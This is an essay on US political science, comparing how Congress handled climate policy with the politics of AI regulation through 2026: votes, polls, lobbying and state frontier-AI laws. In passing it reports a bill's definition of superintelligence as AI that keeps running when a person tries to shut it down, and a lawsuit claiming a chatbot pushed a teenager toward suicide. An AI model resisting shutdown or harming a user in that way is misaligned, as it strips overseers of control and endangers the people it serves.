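In July 1997, a few months before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate a climate treaty, Senators Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, sponsored a resolution on US participation. It opposed any treaty that would require rich countries to cut emissions without also binding developing ones, or that would seriously harm the US economy. The Senate passed it 95 to 0, with five senators not voting (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997).

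The two sponsors voted the same way, although Byrd accepted what the experts said about the science and Hagel rejected it. In the debate, printed in full in the Congressional Record as *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Hagel said that scientists had not come close to concluding that there was a problem. Byrd said that most scientists who study climate thought humans were probably causing some of the change, and that the evidence justified acting now. But he came from a coal state and thought a treaty that exempted China would drive American industry abroad. Wendell Ford, a Democrat from Kentucky, put the loss at up to 600,000 jobs a year.

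The vote is also weak evidence of how many senators opposed climate action, because the resolution was not binding and its conditions were easy to agree with. John Kerry, who had worried about its wording, voted yes, and so did Barbara Boxer and Paul Wellstone, two of the most liberal senators. The Clinton administration later signed the Kyoto treaty but never sent it to the Senate, so senators never voted on the treaty itself.

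Opponents were already disputing the consensus. Hagel quoted three professors who had testified to Senate committees that warming was unproven or not a significant problem. He also put into the record an article by the physicist Fred Singer, who argued that most of the 2,500 scientists said to endorse the IPCC's report were not climate specialists. Dissenting experts can also advise legislators directly, and a senator who wants to hear doubts about the consensus needs only one qualified witness.

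### Why opinion split by party while the science firmed

In 2001, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans told Gallup that rising temperatures were due more to human pollution than to natural changes. By 2026 the figures were 90 percent and 28 percent. If scientists' findings had been the main cause of the change in opinion, both groups should have moved in the same direction, as they do when researchers tell them in an experiment that 97 percent of climate scientists agree.

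Outside experiments, people mostly hear about climate change from politicians or in coverage that also features them. Merkley and Stecula argue in *Party Cues in the News* (2020) that Democratic politicians unintentionally caused much of the Republican skepticism. Voters take cues from leaders they dislike as well as those they like, so a Republican who kept hearing Democrats such as Al Gore call for climate action might conclude that it was a Democratic cause and become more skeptical.

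To test this, the researchers combined nearly 200 polls into an annual measure of skepticism for 1986 to 2014 and a quarterly one starting in 2001. They used software to count party messages and other possible influences in news coverage. Skepticism, including among Republicans, rose and fell with cues from party politicians, especially Democrats. Many things changed in American politics over those years, so the association alone is weak evidence of cause. The researchers therefore added an experiment in which 3,000 people recruited online read messages with different party cues, and they say the results support their explanation.

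A Senate speech can convey a consensus message and a party cue together. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of congressional speeches on climate, opens with a 2018 speech by Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator. According to the study, he treated the science as long settled and spent his time condemning the Republican majority and the fossil fuel industry's money. A Republican listener would learn that scientists agree, but also that Whitehouse considers the Republican Party corrupt.

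Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compares two scientific findings that many conservatives doubt, climate change and evolution. Scientists agree on both, but politicians argue much more about climate change. How closely conservatives follow the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. If distrust of science alone explained their doubts about climate change, following the news should have mattered about equally on the two issues.

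The sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins used quarterly polling from 2002 to 2010 to compare several explanations for changes in public concern about climate change. They found that cues from politicians and campaigning by advocacy groups had important effects, while publishing scientific information had a minimal one. This suggests that the science has little effect on national opinion until someone prominent repeats it, and people's reactions then depend partly on who that is. It doesn't show that people ignore scientists, since most people never see what scientists publish.

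Party cues do not explain every change in opinion. Belief that humans cause warming fell to a low of 50 percent in 2010, and Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal attribute most of the decline in climate belief in those years to the recession. Gallup also reports that the share of people who worried a great deal about warming rose by at least 5 points from the year before in each of three unusually warm winters. Brulle and colleagues found no effect of extreme weather on opinion, but they studied more kinds of weather and earlier years.

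### The 2009 bill and the companies that lobbied on it

The Waxman-Markey bill would have cut US emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and to 83 percent below it by 2050. It relied on cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The House passed it by 219 to 212 in June 2009, with 8 Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. Senate Democrats gave up on it a year later because they were a few votes short.

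The bill's prospects worsened that year as President Obama put health care first, the conservative Tea Party movement grew, and Senator Ted Kennedy's death left the Democrats without the 60 seats they needed to overcome a filibuster. Companies had also spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14 percent of all lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. In *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Kyle Meng explains how he and Ashwin Rode, both economists, estimated how this lobbying affected the bill's chances.

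Lobbying records show how much a company spent but not whether it stood to gain or lose, and companies may misrepresent their interests. Meng and Rode inferred those interests from share prices:

1. During 2009 and 2010, people could bet on whether the US would adopt cap and trade. The price of the bet gives the market's estimate of the probability on each day.
2. If a company's shares tended to fall when that probability rose, after allowing for the rest of the stock market, investors expected the bill to hurt the company.
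3. The size of the fall shows how much. Suppose the probability rises from 40 to 50 percent and a power company's shares drop by 1 percent. Going from no chance to certainty would then cost the company about 10 percent of its value.
4. The researchers matched these gains and losses with each company's lobbying, and used a model of competing lobbyists to work out the bill's chances if nobody had lobbied.

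By this method, the bill would have reduced the total value of listed US companies by about $150 billion. Companies expected to gain from the bill spent more on lobbying than those expected to lose, but the losers' lobbying was more effective per dollar. According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent. Meng and Rode estimate the expected climate damage from that drop at $60 billion.

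The 13-point effect of lobbying is large compared with what public opinion is likely to achieve. In Gilens and Page's survey data, each additional point of public support for a policy was associated with a roughly 0.45-point higher chance of adoption. At that rate, support would have had to rise by about 29 points to offset the lobbying. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from very different methods.

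The estimate depends on the model in the last step, because nobody can observe the same bill without lobbying. The betting market may also have misjudged the bill's chances, and share prices exist only for listed companies. The estimate does not show that lobbying caused the bill to fail, since by these figures the bill would have had a 45 percent chance of failing without lobbying.

### Did public concern move climate votes?

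The Senate never voted on Waxman-Markey, but researchers can compare House members' votes on it with opinion in their districts. Clara Vandeweerdt and two colleagues did this for cap-and-trade bills in both chambers, using MRP to estimate climate concern in each district and state. After adjusting for members' party and ideology, campaign donations and the presence of interest groups, they found that members from more concerned places were more likely to vote for the bills. This relationship was consistent in the House but less so in the Senate, where it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted abstentions as no votes.

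This is surprising, because almost nobody was voting on the issue. In October 2009, around 1 percent of Americans named the environment as the most important problem. The result would make sense if members worried that an opponent could later use their vote against them, or if they shared their neighbors' views.

Some of the polling came after the votes, so voters could have been copying their representatives. The researchers therefore predicted concern from characteristics that districts had before the votes, and got the same result. They acknowledge a harder problem, which is that places that worry about the climate are also liberal in general, so they cannot tell from the data which of the two the members were responding to.

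Weather avoids that problem, since an unusual winter is as likely in a conservative state as in a liberal one. Evan Herrnstadt and Erich Muehlegger found that people search for "climate change" and "global warming" more when local temperatures are extreme or snow is unusually scarce. Between 2004 and 2011, members of Congress were also more likely to take a pro-environment position when their home state was having unusual weather.

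This is better evidence that a change in salience can change a roll-call vote, although members experience the same weather as their constituents and may have been reacting to it themselves. In either case, votes changed from one winter to the next while the share of scientists who agreed stayed the same.

### Why the 2022 law passed

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered about $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and the factories that make them. No Republican in either chamber voted for it, and no Democrat voted for the 2025 law that ended the credit for electric cars and phased out those for wind and solar power early. Both laws also contained much else, including drug price measures in 2022 and income tax cuts in 2025, so neither roll call cleanly measures members' views on climate policy.

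National opinion explains neither vote well, but control of government had changed before each one. At least four in ten Americans had worried a great deal about the climate since 2017, yet Republicans held the Senate and the presidency for the first four of those years and passed nothing comparable. About the same share were worried in 2025, when Congress cut the credits.

Public concern may still have helped to put the Democrats in power. Anthropocene's *Climate concerns are driving small but pivotal shifts in voting choices* (2024) describes an analysis by Matthew Burgess and colleagues. The analysis combined polling data with a simulation of the Electoral College and found that climate concern may have won Joe Biden the 2020 election. Fewer than 45,000 votes in three states kept Biden from an Electoral College tie, so an issue that influenced very few voters could have decided the result.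 Many other issues could have decided it too, and people who already preferred Biden may have adopted his party's view of the climate.

Opinion within each party also fits the votes much better than national opinion does. The average share of Democrats who worried a great deal has been 69 percent since 2017, 20 points higher than from 2009 to 2016, while the Republican average fell from 15 to 11 percent. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans want the federal government to do more. Senators mostly follow their own party's voters on Supreme Court nominees. If they do the same on climate, members of both parties were responding to their own voters when they voted in opposite directions.

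The design of the law also mattered. A climate bill failed in 2009 despite a larger Democratic majority, while one passed a Senate split 50–50 in 2022. Because the later law consisted of taxes and spending, Democrats could use budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority. The Senate had voted in April 2009 not to use it for cap and trade. Subsidies also gave companies something to gain and hid the cost in the federal budget, whereas cap and trade would have raised energy prices. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, whose vote the Democrats needed, had opposed penalties on coal and gas companies but accepted credits. Meng and Rode had similarly suggested giving free cap-and-trade permits to the companies most likely to lobby against the policy.

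Party control was therefore necessary, and the subsidies let a party with no votes to spare pass the bill. Public opinion probably contributed through the 2020 election and Democratic voters' growing concern, but nobody has measured how much.

Supporters of the law had also hoped that its subsidies would be hard to repeal, since much of the new investment went to Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits. Only two House Republicans voted against the final bill cutting the credits in July, so at least 19 of the 21 signers voted for it. The investment in Republican districts may still have saved some of the credits, because those for nuclear power and carbon capture largely remained.

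### How AI's starting point differs

Expert opinion on AI is closer to where expert opinion on climate was in 1997 than in 2022. Most surveyed AI researchers want more safety research, but they disagree about the pace of development and the chance of disaster. Senators could find distinguished witnesses on either side, as Hagel did. Climate scientists also had the IPCC to state their agreement in words that governments had approved. Even so, Congress took 25 years to get from Byrd-Hagel to a major climate law, and it cut back most of that law's wind and solar credits less than three years later.

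Regulating AI divides the parties less than climate action does. Large majorities of both parties favor regulating AI, while the gap between them on federal climate action has not been below 51 points in the decade that Pew has asked, according to Insurance Journal. However, Republicans and Democrats were only 20 points apart on the cause of warming in 2001, so early agreement on AI may not last. The parties already differ on the environmental impact of AI data centers, which worried 56 percent of Democrats and 27 percent of Republicans a great deal in a March 2026 poll by Gallup (2026). This gap may reflect attitudes to the environment more than to AI, since only 6 percent of Republicans worry that much about global warming, according to UPI (2026).

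If Merkley and Stecula are right, support for AI safety could quickly divide by party once one party's leaders make it their cause. Dale Hodge's Republican voters, for example, might turn against safety tests because Democrats kept praising them, even if the Democrats quoted only AI researchers. Advocates would do better to have politicians from both parties deliver the experts' message, or to use no politicians at all.

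The burden of AI rules would be harder for voters to see. A limit on carbon emissions affects what people pay for fuel and electricity, and in 1997 senators could name the coalfields that would lose jobs. Outside tests of the most capable AI models would mainly take money and time from a few companies. But the argument that sank Kyoto in the Senate, that America would hold itself back while China did not, doesn't depend on a visible cost to consumers and is easy to apply to AI.

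Organized opposition is the condition on which the climate case is least encouraging. Gilens and Page's results suggest that winning over some AI companies could help a safety bill a good deal. But in 2009, the companies that stood to gain from Waxman-Markey spent more on lobbying than those that stood to lose, and lobbying still made the bill less likely to pass. Companies that favor safety tests may have to spend far more than opponents just to cancel out their influence.

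## AI bills in Congress and the states, 2024 to 2026

Congress has held many roll-call votes on climate policy but very few on AI. The best-known AI vote came on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The result matched public opinion, since polls showed that most voters opposed the moratorium, but it is not clear evidence that senators were doing what the public wanted. The contest had been close until a few hours before the vote, and senators were under other pressures too.

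### How the moratorium reached the Senate

The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. It was a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. House Republicans put it in President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed on May 22, 2025, by 215 to 214.

That roll call is weak evidence of what House members thought of the moratorium, because most of the bill had nothing to do with AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill but said at a hearing two weeks later that she had changed her mind, according to News From The States.

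In the Senate, Republicans replaced the outright ban with a provision that would deny states some federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure if they regulated AI. The measure was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also supported it, arguing that differing state rules would slow American companies in their race with China. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told Senator Ted Cruz, the measure's main advocate, that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules.

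The moratorium's opponents were an unusual mix. They included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to Senator Maria Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

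Conservative activists also urged voters to contact their senators. Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's podcast and asked listeners to call and reject what he called an "AI amnesty," according to Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). He also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. In Michigan, about 22 calls from constituents were enough to affect a state legislator's vote. However, nobody has published a count of the calls senators received about the moratorium.

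### The polls that opponents cited

Two groups that opposed the moratorium commissioned polls on it. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59 percent of 1,022 voters opposed including it in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50 to 31 percent. In June, YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported legislation "that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years." According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, 55 percent opposed it, 18 percent supported it and 27 percent were unsure.

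The YouGov question is short and fairly neutral, although it omits the supporters' argument about China. Common Sense Media also asked voters a much more leading question, whether they agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade." 81 percent agreed, 22 points more than the share who opposed the moratorium in the same poll.

The Institute for Family Studies itself thinks Americans did not know about the provision when the House passed it. Many respondents probably formed an opinion only when the pollster asked. Those opinions could still worry a senator who expected an opponent to advertise the vote.

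### The deal that collapsed

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans would need to join them. A few days before the vote, Obsolete reported that Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had sent the majority leader a letter asking him to take it out, and that Rand Paul and Josh Hawley had reportedly signed the letter. Two more Republicans had expressed concerns.

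Cruz tried to win Blackburn back. Over the weekend they agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, including those on child safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts using AI to imitate musicians' voices. But a state law would keep its exemption only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, objected that even the ELVIS Act might fail this test.

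On the evening of June 30, Blackburn abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the whole provision. Cruz withdrew the compromise. According to the Congressional Record, he told the Senate that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested a voice vote. Earlier that night, the Senate had used a voice vote to pass an amendment ending unemployment payments to millionaires, so there is no record of how each senator voted on it.

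Senators held a recorded vote on removing the moratorium anyway, some time after 4 a.m. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote to keep it.

### The reasons senators gave

Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and AI imitations of performers, while the states had acted. She added in a statement, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), that the provision could let technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives." Other Republican critics mentioned deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Cantwell cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving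 cars.

Neither sponsor of the amendment cited AI researchers or the risk of catastrophe in these statements. Greene came closer when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, but as a House member she had no vote on the amendment. AI safety advocates did campaign against the moratorium, so experts may have influenced some senators in private. In public, though, the sponsors made the kinds of arguments that had done well in the message tests, where jobs and children ranked first and existential risk last.

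### Why 99 to 1 reveals so little

Because responsiveness is a slope, a researcher can estimate it only if some legislators vote differently from others. Suppose 50 percent of voters opposed the moratorium in one state and 65 percent in another. If the senators from both states voted to remove it, the slope is zero. With 99 identical votes, the slope for the whole Senate is close to zero even if every senator followed the polls.

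Congruence can be high even when public opinion didn't influence the vote. If more people in every state opposed the moratorium than supported it, then 99 of 100 senators voted with public opinion in their state. Their congruence score would be the same if they had ignored their constituents and listened to governors.

The final votes also came after the outcome was clear. Once 51 senators were going to remove the provision, the other Republicans couldn't save it, and voting no would only have given a future opponent material for an ad. Cruz is the clearest example, because he voted to remove the moratorium after spending weeks trying to save it. The 99 votes therefore include senators who had opposed it all along and senators who gave up on it that night.

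The decisions of the few Republicans who publicly opposed the moratorium earlier are more informative. Republican voters also opposed it, so these decisions fit the pattern in votes on Supreme Court nominees, where senators mostly followed their own party's voters. However, these senators also heard from Republican governors and conservative activists, and Blackburn had Nashville's music industry to protect. There are too few senators to separate these influences.

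Cruz claimed that his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. He had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, also said that only hours before the vote it had looked as if it might survive. Public opinion did not change between Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning, so the same opinion was compatible with either a five-year moratorium or none.

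Another vote that night shows that popularity alone is not enough to pass an amendment. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed cutting Medicare drug prices in half and using the savings to cover dental, vision and hearing care. He claimed that over 80 percent of Americans supported both ideas. The amendment needed 60 votes and got 47, all from the Democratic side.

### Preemption without a vote

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn to add it to the annual defense bill. In a November poll reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1*, 57 percent of voters opposed it and 19 percent supported it, almost the same as in June. Negotiators left preemption out of the final text, so no member had to vote on it separately.

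In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband program from states with AI laws that the department considered too onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). This closely resembled the condition that 99 senators had rejected five months earlier, but the order did not need a vote. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and by June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts.

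### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models began as part of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June 2026. The draft combined new duties for AI companies with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies develop AI models. Labor unions and consumer groups objected to the ban. An AI safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the co-chairs of a House Democratic AI commission refused to treat the draft as a basis for discussion.

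The draft would have had to go through as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its authors split it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills containing most of the package got through the House Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the two introduced on July 23. Companies that train the largest models would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organizations check their work. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The act is fairly similar to the invented bill on outside safety tests that Dale Hodge plans to vote against.

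The Energy and Commerce Committee received the bill, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Instead, Trahan spent November rewriting the bill. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted these changes by December 1 and that Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

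Democrats were due to take over both chambers in January, so Trahan needed Republican votes in the House less. A version that pleases her own party may do better in a House roll call but be less likely to become law, because President Trump could still veto it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had created a federal safety agency. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). AI researchers do not agree on measures this strong, and in the AI Impacts survey,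 as many preferred a faster pace of development as a slower one. Expert support for the FRONTIER Act is more plausible, although researchers who want more safety research do not necessarily support any particular law.

By the start of December 2026, neither chamber appears to have held a recorded floor vote on frontier AI safety. The 99–1 vote came closest, because it protected the states' freedom to pass their own safety laws. In 2025, Congress passed a law against publishing sexual images, including deepfakes, without the subject's consent. The House approved it 409 to 2, but the Senate passed it without a roll call.

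### A vote on data centers

On November 9, 2026, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which deals with permits for energy and construction projects. The bill covers data centers, where companies train and run AI, but has no rules on what AI models may do.

The Senate passed the bill on November 19 by the smaller margin of 62 to 33 and sent it to the House, according to The News International's *US Senate passes bipartisan permitting bill to speed energy and grid projects* (2026). A vote to take up a bill can attract senators who want to amend it or appear open to it, so such a vote is a poor measure of support for the bill.

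Even the final vote is hard to interpret. The bill speeds up permits for data centers, power plants and pipelines, but it also aims to make large users of electricity pay for the infrastructure they need. A senator whose voters dislike data centers could vote yes to protect those voters' electricity bills or no to slow construction. Environmental groups opposed the bill because it would limit legal challenges to fossil fuel projects.

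### California's SB 1047 and two very different polls

State legislatures have held recorded votes on AI safety, but Congress has not. The first major test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and some expensive modified versions of them. The bill would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and it would have let the state sue them if their failure to take reasonable care caused a catastrophe.

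Famous AI researchers disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng of Stanford. Legislators could therefore easily cite an expert to justify either vote.

Legislators could also choose between polls with opposite results. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, told Californians that the bill would require companies to test advanced AI for safety and make them liable if they caused catastrophic harm without taking precautions. In late August, 70 percent supported it and 13 percent opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that it would create a new regulatory agency, that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that companies might leave the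 state. Given that description, 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it.

The 42-point gap is more than twenty times the gain of 1 or 2 points from a consensus message. The Chamber's question was the more misleading of the two, since few small startups spend $100 million on training a model. But it may better reflect what voters would hear in a campaign, where opponents also describe the bill. Neither poll shows how Californians would have judged the bill after a fair summary with arguments from both sides.

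The State Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 to 1. In August, Wiener accepted amendments that removed a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the new version by 30 to 9. Senate opposition had grown from one vote to nine even though the bill was weaker and public support, as measured by the AI Policy Institute, had risen from 59 percent in July. Technology companies and several members of Congress had campaigned against the bill that summer.

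Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. Overriding him would have required two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed with enough votes in the Senate but six too few in the Assembly. The legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979.

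### The state laws that followed

| Bill | Recorded votes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Senate 32–1, Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 after amendments | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Senate 29–8 on the final version | Newsom signed it |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22 | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after negotiating a weaker text |
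| HB 286 (Utah, 2026) | House committee in favor, with no dissent | It died in the Senate |

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on AI rules. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, co-led the group. In June 2025 it recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener built SB 53 around similar ideas. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans but omits the liability for catastrophes that companies had fought in SB 1047. Legislators also removed a requirement in an earlier draft for outside audits starting in 2030.

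Experts clearly influenced SB 53, but by advising the governor directly. Nothing suggests that Californians' support for regulation grew between the veto and the signing. The bill had become easier for companies to accept, and the AI company Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final vote.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by lopsided margins in June 2025, with support from Hinton and Bengio. Its sponsors cited a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the bill. Before signing it in December, Hochul got the legislature's leaders to agree to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The version legislators voted for in June therefore never took effect. A senator's yes vote shows that he supported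 this stronger version, but not whether he would have fought for it.

Illinois also developed a frontier safety law, SB 315. Saxena reports that Trahan's office listed Illinois, California and New York among the states whose frontier laws the June draft in Congress would have replaced with federal rules.

### Utah and the White House letter

Utah's HB 286 failed despite very little visible opposition in the legislature. Its author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican who used to work at Google. The bill would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Developers with popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan.

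On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's AI bill and considered it "unfixable." Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had no dissenting votes in a House committee but died in the Senate, and concludes that the administration helped stop it. The letter probably mattered, since Republicans control the Utah legislature and a president of their own party had asked them to drop the bill. But the bill might have died anyway, as many do in a short legislative session.

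Fiefia defied the White House and still won the Republican primary in June, taking 69.5 percent of the vote against a sitting state senator. His party's voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but the bill did not make him unacceptable to them.

### Who decides whether there is a vote

Agenda control is the power to decide which proposals reach a vote, and in what form. In Congress it belongs mostly to committee chairs and the majority party's leaders. According to Obsolete, some opponents of the moratorium worried before the Senate vote that even if they found enough votes to remove it, the majority leader would restore it in a final amendment with many of the party's other priorities. Republicans who disliked the moratorium would then have had to reject all those priorities to stop it.

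Party leaders' power to decide which bills get a vote distorts the evidence available to researchers. Leaders prefer votes that unite their own party or embarrass the other. A bill that would split the majority party may never get a roll call, so studies of recorded votes omit it. The few recorded AI votes in Congress, such as 99–1 and 409–2, make members look much more united than they probably would be on a bill requiring safety tests.

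For a campaign built on expert consensus, getting a bill to a vote matters as much as winning the vote. Suppose news of the experts' survey makes Hodge 2 percentage points more likely to vote for safety tests if the bill reaches the floor. If the bill has only a 1 in 10 chance of getting there, the survey adds 0.2 points to the probability that he casts a yes vote. Persuading the chair of his committee to schedule the bill could raise that probability far more, but the chair is elected by voters in a different district.

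## AI as an issue in the 2026 midterm elections

By the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Congress had held so few roll-call votes on AI that voters could hardly judge their members by them. Many candidates campaigned on AI anyway, mostly by attacking data centers, and two networks of political groups spent heavily to elect members who shared their views on AI rules. Democrats won both chambers. Polls give very different impressions of how much AI affected the results.

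### One percent or 56 percent

In the exit poll that NBC and CNN used, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and 33 percent called them a major factor. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives the combined figure of 56 percent. But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters after the election what had driven their vote, 1 percent named AI. The firm's head, Brent Buchanan, gave that figure at a Newsweek webinar described in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). Two October polls had similarly low results, one cited in Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) and the other in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

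| Poll | What it asked | Answer for AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in the person's vote for Congress | Under 1% |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the person's vote | 1% |
| NBC and CNN exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centers were | 23% crucial, 33% major |

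These results can all be right. When voters name a single issue, only those who put AI first choose it. When they rate AI separately, they can call it crucial and say the same of five other issues. Suppose every voter in Dale Hodge's district cares most about the cost of living, then corruption, then AI, and considers all three crucial. In the exit poll, 100 percent would call AI crucial, but in the other polls nobody would name it.

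Voters' ratings of an issue's importance probably exaggerate its effect on their votes. People may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that a subject in the news didn't matter to them, and a lifelong Democrat can call AI a major factor even though she would have voted for the Democrat anyway. The state results also look suspiciously similar. The Cato Institute reports that 55 percent of voters in Ohio, 57 percent in Texas and 53 percent in Mississippi called AI and data centers crucial or major. Ohio had about half of the country's local ballot measures on data centers and a Senate race in which the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, called his opponent "the face of data centers." If the ratings measured how many votes the issue changed, Ohio's figure would probably be higher than the national one.

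Asking voters to name a single issue can understate their concern about AI. A voter who blames a data center for her electricity bill may answer "the cost of living," as *Reason* points out.

A legislator has to worry about people who would vote differently because of an issue. In Hodge's district of 300,000 voters, 1 percent is 3,000 people. If a quarter of them switched over his vote on AI, he would lose 750 votes to his opponent, changing the margin by half a percentage point. If a quarter of the 23 percent who called AI crucial did the same, he would lose 17,250 votes, or almost 6 percent of all those cast. That would make a vote on AI nearly as dangerous as the 2010 vote on health care, which lost Democrats about 8 points by one estimate. Nothing else in the 2026 results suggests an effect so large.

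The single-issue question is therefore the better guide to how many votes AI moved in 2026, although it misses people who rank AI third but see little difference between the candidates on other issues. The rating is more useful for guessing how many people would pay attention if an opponent advertised Hodge's vote. Cygnal's own poll suggests that voters would tolerate or even welcome action on AI even if the issue didn't decide their vote. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

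### Corruption and the cost of living

Other issues mattered more to voters, however pollsters asked the question. In the AP Voter Poll, more than half of voters called government corruption crucial to their vote, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living, according to Boak, Yoo and Lodhi's *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). The share for corruption was over twice the share who called AI and data centers crucial in the NBC and CNN poll, although the two surveys may have worded the question differently.

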